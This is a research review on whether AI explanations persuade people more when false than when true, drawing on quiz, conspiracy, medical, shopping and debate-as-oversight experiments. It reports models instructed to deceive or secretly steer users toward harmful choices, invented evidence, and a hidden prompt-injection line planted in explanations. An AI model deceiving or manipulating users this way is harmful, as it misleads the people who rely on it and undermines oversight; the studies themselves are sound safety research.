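In the last chat of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded 82 percent of people when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true. People's confidence moved 37 points toward false answers and 29 points toward true ones. Both differences were in the opposite direction to the preregistered prediction that true claims would be more persuasive, but neither was significant.

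The second experiment was the same, except that participants didn't find out after each chat whether their answer was right. An exploratory analysis again found no truth advantage in the last chat. The difference in how far confidence moved was only 0.1 points.

False answers had slightly higher compliance in both experiments, but the combined difference is only about one standard error. The combined data are compatible with anything from a truth advantage of roughly five percentage points to a deception advantage of almost 20, so they don't show that true and false arguments are equally persuasive. Compliance was also so high (79 percent in the first experiment and 89 percent in the second) that neither kind of argument could have done much better than the other.

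### A truth advantage when people were confident

In the fourth experiment, the last chat was about a question the participant had answered with high confidence, rightly or wrongly. The researchers again predicted a truth advantage in their preregistration, and this time they found one (*p* = .002 for human and AI advisers together). Human advisers persuaded 65 percent of people when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood (*p* = .001). For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 percent (*p* = .060).

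The AI result is inconclusive on its own. The gap for humans was about twice as large, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't significant (*p* = .27), so the experiment doesn't show that the truth advantage is smaller with AI advisers. Jones and colleagues think it may be smaller, because a strong persuader can make a good case for anything. They cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which more skilled persuaders had a smaller truth advantage when they argued without an opponent.

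Human advisers had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could check whether they were arguing against their own initial answer. Advisers who were doing so persuaded 74 percent of people when the answer they argued for was true and 26 percent when it was false. Advisers arguing for their own initial answer persuaded 56 percent and 43 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. Another possible explanation is that some of these questions were easier. When an adviser argued for a false answer against their own view, the adviser and the participant had both chosen the right answer, which is more likely when that answer is fairly obvious.

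Some evidence from the earlier experiments also suggests that confidence explains the different results. The first chat in each session was about a question the participant felt sure about, and the adviser had no track record yet. In the first chats of the first two experiments, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84 percent of people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 57 percent when it was false (*p* = .002). The same model showed no truth advantage with the same students in the last chat. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis.

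### The pooled analysis

In another exploratory analysis, Jones and colleagues combined all the disagreement trials in which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its track record. These were the first chats of all four experiments and the last chats of the first, second and fourth. In these 677 trials, the AI persuaded people 81 percent of the time when its answer was true and 71 percent when it was false (*p* = .011).

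The gap depended on how confident people had been. The table shows the compliance rates predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

| Initial confidence | Person wrong, AI argues for the truth | Person right, AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but it made little difference to people who were wrong. The truth advantage therefore exists almost entirely because people who are confident and right resist persuasion.

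The figures for 50 percent confidence are less certain than they look because most people in these trials were either very unsure or very sure. The model's estimate for the middle comes from a line fitted mostly to the two ends. Extended to 20 percent confidence, the same line predicts compliance of about 92 percent for false answers and 87 percent for true ones, but as the first two experiments show, the data can't establish a deception advantage there.

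Most of the low-confidence cases also came from last chats, while all the first chats covered high-confidence questions, so something else about first chats could have contributed to the pattern. The link between confidence and the truth advantage was significant among first chats alone (*p* = .028), but not quite among last chats alone (*p* = .083).

The advantage also varied a lot between questions. It was positive for most but reversed for a few. For example, the AI had more success arguing that the repeating decimal 0.999... doesn't equal 1 than arguing that it does. The two are equal, but many people find this hard to believe.

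Even if the pattern is real, the truth advantage may not come from truth itself. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would normally answer these questions correctly, so when they argued for the truth, they were also arguing for the answer they would have given anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that a model might argue better for such answers. If so, a model that had learned a false answer in training could be just as persuasive when it was wrong. The human advisers are some evidence against this explanation, because they were very successful at arguing for true answers that they had initially rejected.

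The advantage also has limited practical scope. Participants were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and people presumably tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

### Chats compared with bare verdicts

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some students to see a message instead of having a chat. The message, labeled as coming from an LLM assistant, gave the supposedly correct answer without any reasons.

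The last question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, and the AI always gave the wrong answer. It persuaded 42 percent of students in chats and 17 percent when it gave only a verdict, a highly significant difference in a preregistered comparison. Confidence moved 39 points toward the wrong answer in chats and 20 points after a verdict alone.

This is good evidence that a false answer becomes more persuasive when an AI argues for it. The effect is much larger than in the headline experiment, where deceptive reasons added the equivalent of about six points out of 100. But in a chat, the model could also answer objections and try to build rapport, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the explanations.

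The researchers had to use the first four questions to compare true with false answers. Among students who received no feedback, the AI's chats changed 81 percent of wrong answers when it argued for the truth and 48 percent of right answers when it argued for a falsehood. Bare verdicts showed no such advantage for the truth, changing 25 percent of answers when they were true and 32 percent when they were false.

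People who are confidently right may have better grounds for their answers than people who are equally confident but wrong. If this difference were enough to produce a truth advantage, true verdicts should have done better than false ones even when they were bare, without any arguments. They didn't, which suggests that the advantage depends on what happens in the chat.

However, this comparison was exploratory, and it can't fully separate the effect of a true answer from the effect of the adviser's track record, because each adviser argued for the truth in either all or none of the first four chats. In the first chat, before there was a track record, the students without feedback complied 65 percent of the time with true answers and 59 percent with false ones. This difference was far from significant, and it grew over the following chats. But a good track record without feedback didn't make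 the AI more persuasive in the last chat, so the record alone is unlikely to explain the growing difference.

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the content of all the chats in the four experiments. It found false statements in 94 percent of the chats in which the AI advisers defended a false answer, and in 7 percent of those in which they defended a true one. The advisers also used more calculations and scientific principles when arguing for the truth. Only 51 of the 3,563 chats involved paltering, meaning they contained misleading statements but no false ones, although the researchers' own coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. The results therefore mostly concern outright falsehoods, which an informed person may find easier to spot than a misleading selection of facts.

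### When the AI gave up its position

The AI advisers sometimes abandoned the answer they were supposed to defend, although they were instructed not to. They did so in 8 percent of chats about false answers, but in only one of 1,467 chats about true ones. On disagreement trials, participants complied 71 percent of the time when the AI held its position and 8 percent of the time when it gave in.

When defending a false answer, the AI conceded more often to people who had initially disagreed with it (11 percent of chats) than to people who had agreed (2.6 percent). But it sometimes conceded without pressure from the participant. About a fifth of the 119 concessions came in its first message, and 14 corrected a person who already believed the false answer.

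Some false answers were also much harder to defend than others. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54 percent of the chats in which it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. This question accounted for almost half of all AI concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none. Any attempt to explain the wrong answer soon contradicts the fact that the starter doubles every day.

Concessions could create a truth advantage even if people were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones. To test this possibility, Jones and colleagues removed the 12 trials with concessions from the pooled analysis. Compliance with false answers rose from 71 to 73 percent, while compliance with true ones stayed at 81 percent. Without those trials, the overall truth advantage was just short of statistical significance (*p* = .053), and the link between the advantage and people's confidence was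 slightly stronger.

Removing these trials may also have removed some of the real effect. If a participant understood the question well enough to force the AI to concede, the AI would probably have failed to persuade them even without the concession. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the corrected figure as a lower bound.

The fourth experiment is a cleaner test because GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 chats, so its 15-point truth advantage can't be due to concessions. That advantage wasn't quite statistically significant, though. Before this experiment, the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and five others because the AI conceded too often on them. The remaining false answers were probably easier to defend on average, which may have made the truth advantage smaller than it would have been with the full set of questions.

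Researchers should exclude concessions when testing whether people can detect a false argument, because the AI stopped making that argument, but include them when measuring how much damage a model can do when its operator tells it to deceive. Concessions made a bigger difference in an experiment in which Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories. The model argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these chats, and participants' belief fell by 14 points on average.

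### Other experiments that took starting beliefs into account

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at grades and other data, made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the AI either gave no explanation or showed which data had mattered most, using highlights, a bar chart or text.

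When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. This 14-point advantage for truth is close to the 15 points for GPT-5, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers made the AI err by scripting its suggestions in one round and limiting a real model's training in the other. Its explanations only described how much each piece of data counted and weren't written to persuade. The researchers didn't ask people how confident they were, so those who were right may also have been surer of their answers. The AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, and people may have found those cases easier or harder than the rest.

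The advantage nearly disappeared among people with no experience of AI. When given text explanations, 77 percent of them switched when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. People with AI experience switched 51 percent of the time when it was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these differences between groups, and they chose their analyses after noticing that many participants had barely read the explanations. In one round, an explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87 percent of participants missed it.

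Costello and colleagues controlled starting beliefs by asking people to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. In their first experiment, participants rated their theory at 55 out of 100 on average. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The difference in size between these changes was not significant (95 percent confidence interval about −1 to +4 points). An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

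A starting score of 55 can rise by 45 points or fall by 55. Arguments for the theories produced about 30 percent of the possible rise, and arguments against them produced 22 percent of the possible fall, so the false side has a small lead by this measure. In log-odds, the two changes are closer in size, at +0.58 and −0.49.

A rating of 55 is slightly above the midpoint. On the confidence scale Jones and colleagues used, it corresponds to about 10 percent confidence that the theory is true. So two research groups using very different topics found no clear advantage for truth over falsehood among people who were largely undecided.

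## Why a false argument might persuade more, and why it might not

Costello and colleagues introduce their conspiracy experiments with one plausible reason why false arguments might persuade more and one why they might not. A persuader who is free to lie can use whatever argument is most compelling, but true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them.

### The freedom to make things up

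An honest arguer can use only true claims, while a deceptive one can use true or false claims. The deceptive arguer can therefore make any argument the honest one can. If both choose the most persuasive argument available to them, the deceptive arguer will be at least as persuasive.

In symbols, let *T*(*C*) be the set of arguments for a conclusion *C* that contain only true claims, let *A*(*C*) be the set of all arguments for *C*, and let *p* measure how persuasive an argument is. Since *T*(*C*) is part of *A*(*C*),

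max *p* over *A*(*C*) ≥ max *p* over *T*(*C*)

This is correct, but it compares arguments for the same conclusion, *C*. The experiments on deceptive explanations compare arguments for opposite conclusions, and an argument for one is rarely any use for the other. On the sourdough question, an honest adviser can point to the daily doubling. An adviser who has to defend day 5 can invent anything, but can't use the doubling and may not find another argument as good.

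In many of these experiments, including the quiz with Claude and the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the honest side was also free to lie, so that freedom alone can't explain any difference in how persuasive the two sides were.

The argument also assumes that the deceptive arguer knows what will persuade people. Having more arguments to choose from can't hurt an arguer who always picks the most persuasive one, but it can lead others to pick a worse one, as GPT-3 probably did in some of its trivia explanations.

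### Novelty

False stories can also be more surprising than true ones, because whoever makes them up doesn't have to stick to what happened. If surprising claims hold people's attention and seem informative, they might also be more convincing. The usual evidence for this comes from Twitter, and the MIT group cited it to explain its main results.

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet false news than true news, after controlling for many other factors. The study covered about 126,000 news stories that some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. It classified the stories as true or false using six fact-checking organizations, which agreed 95 to 98 percent of the time. The most widely shared 1 percent of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while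 true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories were also more novel. Bots spread true and false news at the same rate, so the difference came from human users.

This is strong evidence about sharing, but people can share a story because it is shocking or ridiculous, without believing it. Vosoughi and colleagues found that replies to false stories expressed more surprise, fear and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. These replies give little reason to think people found the false stories more credible.

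The true and false stories on Twitter also covered different subjects. Someone inventing a rumor can choose the most exciting subject, but an AI explaining a given headline can't. Much of the novelty may have come from the stories themselves rather than from the reasons anyone gave for believing them.

Surprise can also make a claim harder to accept. Suppose an argument is strong enough to multiply the odds of a claim by four. Someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should now give it 80 percent, an increase of 30 percentage points. Someone who found it very surprising and gave it only 5 percent should now give it about 17 percent, an increase of 12 points.

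Costello and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they asked participants how much new information the AI had given them. In their first experiment, the average rating was 6.15 out of 10 when GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory and 5.14 when it argued against one. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Yet these arguments didn't change beliefs significantly more than the arguments against the theories did. Either novelty adds little to persuasion, or the arguments against the theories had some other advantage that offset it.

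Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory strongly affected what people wrote, while arguments for one had little effect, even though both had changed their beliefs. This is the opposite of the pattern on Twitter, and it shows that what people share is a poor guide to what they believe.

### Fitting in with everything else

The main argument that truth has an advantage is that true statements never contradict one another. A false answer always conflicts with some facts, and someone who defends it has to deny those facts, explain them away or keep them out of the conversation. A listener who already knows one of these facts, or asks a question that brings one up, may notice that something is wrong.

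In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give an example from a game they played informally. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge who can't see it. Alice truthfully says it's a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob has to claim it's a dog, so he says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie that fits with the first. Each player can reveal one pixel to the judge, so Alice can eventually prove Bob wrong about a specific point.

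In an experiment with software players, the liar won less often when it had to stick to one story. The players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge and saw six pixels. Neither player could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. When the liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games. When any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4 percent. With four pixels, the honest player won 85.2 percent under the first rule and 59.7 percent under the second.

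A chatbot with an assigned answer is in a similar position to the liar who has to name a digit. Jones and colleagues found that the AI gave up some false answers because they were too hard to defend consistently. Unlike the software players, though, a chatbot can make up evidence, as Claude did with the monastery register.

Contradictions also help only listeners who know enough to spot them. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that truth had an advantage among confident people but not among unsure ones. Even people who spot a contradiction may trust the chatbot over their own memory.

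### Lying with and without an opponent

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's arguments. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The correct numbers are 15 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong number and asks her to divide it again. After at most seven rounds, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge can check whether that number is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes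 about 30 rounds, so the judge can catch a lie about the total without having to count all the primes by hand.

The method depends on Bob knowing which half contains the error. A person alone with a chatbot could ask for the same breakdown but wouldn't know which half to examine. If Alice keeps her lie in one place and the person picks halves at random, they will reach the false claim only about once in a hundred tries. A chatbot that explains its answer without an opponent can also leave out the facts that count against that answer.

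Irving and colleagues recognize this difference, writing that debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, while a related method assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie. People who chat with a single AI adviser have to rely on questioning. Even for debate, Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test, and they note that a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

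In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how much an opponent affects human judges' accuracy. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Some followed a debate between two LLMs that had the full text. Others heard from a single LLM, called a consultant, which argued for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate.

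The opponent therefore helped, but lone consultants also did much better when they were honest. Even if every judge with an honest consultant answered correctly, judges with a deceptive one must have been right about 56 percent of the time for the average to reach 78. Deceptive consultants could have lowered accuracy by 60 points but lowered it by at most about four, while honest consultants must have raised it by much more than that.

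A tool that checked quotations probably explains much of this large truth advantage. The debating LLMs could quote from the story, and the judges saw whether each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, an LLM could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. Most chatbot users can look things up, but nothing marks fabricated evidence for them.

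Khan and colleagues also made the LLMs more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. In this experiment, the judge was an LLM too. The selection helped the side with the right answer more in debates, but with a single consultant it helped the wrong side more and made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. If so, a truth advantage measured with one model might shrink once someone optimizes that model for persuasion.

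Part of the advantage might also come from the model's own views. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four LLMs argued about 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They won more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand, both in debates and when arguing alone. But another LLM rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. The judge was also an LLM, and across repeated arguments on the same question from lone persuaders, it chose the same side 78 percent of the time. The models may have won more often with their favored positions because the judge already favored them too.

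### What opinion studies add

Researchers can use questions of opinion, such as whether the government should regulate AI companions, to test fairly whether a model is more persuasive when it is allowed to make things up. They can keep the conclusion the same and vary only what the model may say to support it. But these questions usually have no correct answer, so they can't show whether people are easier to persuade of truths or falsehoods.

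*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024), an early study of this kind, had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims, two opposing ones on each of 28 topics. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Claude models wrote the arguments under four instructions. One called for logical reasoning, one for the techniques of an expert persuasive writer, and one for a case that would win over skeptics. The fourth, labeled "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources.

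The deceptive instruction produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Anthropic shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't report a significance test for this comparison. Telling a model that it may invent statistics also prompts it to include statistics, so readers may have responded to the amount of evidence rather than to the false parts of it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the arguments were short texts that readers had no chance to ask questions about.

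In the same study's control condition, Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's opinions hardly changed. This supports the idea that false arguments fail when they conflict with something the listener knows well, although a newer model in a conversation might be more persuasive.

The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them to adopt a particular position. The study counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. The researchers measured agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with those for people who had no such conversation. They also used an LLM to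 check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Of the eight instructions tested, the most effective told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the others.

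The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
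| Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but they usually led the models to make more claims too. Hackenburg and colleagues think people were persuaded by the larger number of claims. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, the less accurate conversations contained at least 15 true claims instead of fewer than eight, along with many more false ones.

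To separate the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of making more claims, the researchers compared conditions with similar total numbers of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary the number of false claims, so other differences between the conditions could have hidden an effect.

The instruction to fabricate information was randomized, but it was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points compared with the ordinary request for information. The loss of 0.7 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3. This rules out a large gain from this instruction, but we can learn little from it about a model that makes up most of its evidence.

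If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, lying helps most when a persuader has few true claims to use. A model can find plenty of true claims to support most political positions, so adding false ones may help little. Conspiracy theories usually have much less real evidence behind them, which would explain why GPT-4o promoted them far less effectively when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate claims.

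## Differences between subjects and kinds of task

Besides the supply of true evidence, three differences between subjects should affect how well a deceptive explanation works: whether the listener knows anything relevant, whether they can check the answer on the spot, and whether there is a settled fact.

The sourdough question has a settled answer that anyone can check by counting back from day 10. The question about Luther's first name also has a settled answer, but nothing in the chat lets people check it, so they rely on memory. Policy questions usually have no correct answer, so studies of them can only test whether a persuader is more persuasive when it invents evidence or hides its aim.

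Studies also differ in whether researchers had the persuader argue for a wrong answer or used the model's own mistakes. Mistakes are closer to what users normally encounter, but the comparison is less fair, because a model tends to go wrong on questions that are hard or lack good evidence, and people may find those questions harder too.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) mainly studied honest mistakes. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Crowd workers had written the claims to fool other people, using Wikipedia articles. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

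Five groups of 16 people judged whether claims were true. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, both, or two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

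| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy by 14 points, making them less accurate than a coin toss. Many said that the explanation had looked convincing, especially with its quotations from the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Right explanations had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 26 points.

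Right explanations had a larger effect than wrong ones on all three scales, whereas in the quiz with Claude the choice of scale changes which had the larger effect. Right explanations achieved 67 percent of the possible gain, and wrong ones 29 percent of the possible loss. The changes in log-odds were 1.45 and 0.58. The evidence is modest because each group had only 16 people. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations puts the difference at a little over one standard error in points and a little over two in shares of the possible change.

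The wrong explanations were also worse arguments. When people rejected one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41 percent of cases). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. ChatGPT sometimes contradicted itself even when it was instructed to defend the wrong side. When it had to argue against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it objected that the planet has 14.

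People who saw the evidence passages as well as a wrong explanation were right 43 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. They spent longer on each claim, about 2.7 minutes instead of one minute, so they probably read at least some of the passages.

Seeing arguments for both sides helped people avoid ChatGPT's mistakes but also made its correct answers less useful. Because ChatGPT was right much more often than wrong, overall accuracy works out to about 69 percent with both sides, compared with 74 percent with a single explanation.

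### Right and wrong arguments side by side

A year earlier, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had tested human-written arguments for both sides. They hired 14 experienced writers to read long texts, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for assigned answers to questions about them. The assigned answer was wrong half the time, so the deception was deliberate. Each argument came with up to three excerpts from the text.

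Then 194 other people answered the questions, with 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material. With the story alone, they got 63 to 70 percent right, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong option. With excerpts for both options, they got 72 to 74 percent right, and with excerpts and arguments, 68 to 72 percent.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges could abstain. They chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time with excerpts, 72.8 percent when they also saw arguments, and 72.2 percent after the counter-arguments. The arguments had no significant effect.

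Readers in these studies always saw the two opposing arguments together, which allows a fair comparison of the two but doesn't show what either does alone. Accuracy was about two to five points lower than with excerpts only. It would have dropped much further if the false arguments had been much more persuasive than the true ones, so they may have had a slight advantage, or none. This is a little surprising, because the researchers rated a sample of arguments in the follow-up and found those for the right answers better.

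In a survey after the first study, 21 of 91 people said they had distrusted and ignored both arguments, some from the start and some after being misled. Ignoring them would have kept accuracy close to the level with excerpts only, however persuasive the false arguments were.

### Medical answers for lay readers and doctors

Most patients know too little medicine to recognize a bad answer and can't quickly check one. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated 56 percent of its answers as highly accurate. The rest, which contained GPT-3's own errors, counted as low in accuracy.

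In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95 percent of GPT-3's accurate answers valid, 87 percent of its inaccurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 respectively on a five-point scale, but the differences were not significant.

Inaccurate answers were therefore almost as convincing as accurate ones. This may exaggerate how easily errors pass, because an answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". The doctors may have scored low partly because participants found their writing significantly harder to understand than GPT-3's. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they believed before reading, so the study measures how credible the answers were, not how much they changed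 anyone's mind.

Doctors have medical knowledge that lay readers lack. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Any errors in the LLM's answers were again its own mistakes. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

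Physicians adopted the model's answer 64 percent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own right answer 35 percent of the time when the model was wrong. This 29-point difference is too large to be chance, but it may have arisen because the physicians were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

Physicians followed the model's answer more often when they judged that at least one citation supported it. In those cases, they adopted 77 percent of its correct answers and abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65 percent). When they saw no supporting citation, the figures were 34 and 8 percent. With a supporting citation, physicians therefore followed correct advice only 12 points more often than wrong advice, and with so few cases, that difference could be chance. However, some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because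 they already found the answer convincing.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
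|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

In the mammogram study, experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Confidence had a similar effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. However, the suggestions in the mammogram study were ratings, not arguments, so the results may not apply to explanations. More direct evidence comes from a dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, summarized in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). When an LLM explained its diagnoses, lay people became more inclined to defer to it, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

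Explanations don't seem to help doctors notice AI errors much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports an experiment with 457 clinicians on the causes of acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points even though it explained its output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from an LLM often failed to improve their diagnosis, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help, though that estimate is extremely imprecise.

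### Purchases, personal problems and policy

Many practical questions have no settled answer, but some choices are clearly worse than others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people such choices. About half picked products, such as a fitness tracker, for a shopper with a stated budget and needs. The others chose how to cope with a personal problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each choice, the researchers designed one good option and three harmful ones. One type of harmful product, for instance, had a low initial price but required an expensive subscription.

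Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, chatted with GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o was a neutral assistant. Two others had secret instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics. The deception was deliberate but consisted mostly of hiding this aim. The version with tactics made up information in only 4 percent of its messages about products and 2 percent of those about personal problems.

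In conversations about products, people switched to a harmful option, including from another harmful one, in 28 percent of cases with the neutral assistant and about 60 percent with either manipulative version. (The paper's abstract gives 36 percent for the neutral assistant, but its results section and tables give 28.) For personal problems, the figures were 13 percent and about 42 percent. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made no significant difference.

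In Sabour and colleagues' study, manipulation was about equally effective for purchases and personal problems. Compared with the neutral assistant, it added 31 to 33 points for products and 29 to 30 for personal problems. The researchers conclude that people are easier to manipulate about purchases, possibly because they see AI as objective in financial matters, but the gap between the two kinds of task was almost as large with the neutral assistant. The gap probably arose because the good option was harder to recognize among the products. Before the conversation, people gave the best product an average rating of 6.2 to 6.5 and the best way of coping 6.9 to 7.4.

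The ratings also allow a rough comparison of good and bad advice. The neutral assistant raised the rating of the best option by 1.0 points in both subjects, while the manipulative version without the list of tactics raised the rating of the option it promoted by 1.5 points for products and 1.4 for personal problems. As a share of the largest possible increase, bad advice had the larger effect on products (34 against 26 percent) and good advice on personal problems (37 against 34 percent). Only the manipulative versions had instructions to push a particular option, which may explain their larger increases in points.

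Google DeepMind's experiments avoid this problem by giving both versions of the model the same goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two dietary supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and there was no correct choice in any of the tasks.

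In both AI conditions, Gemini had the hidden goal of winning people over to an assigned side. One set of instructions called for manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A control group read flip cards that favored one side.

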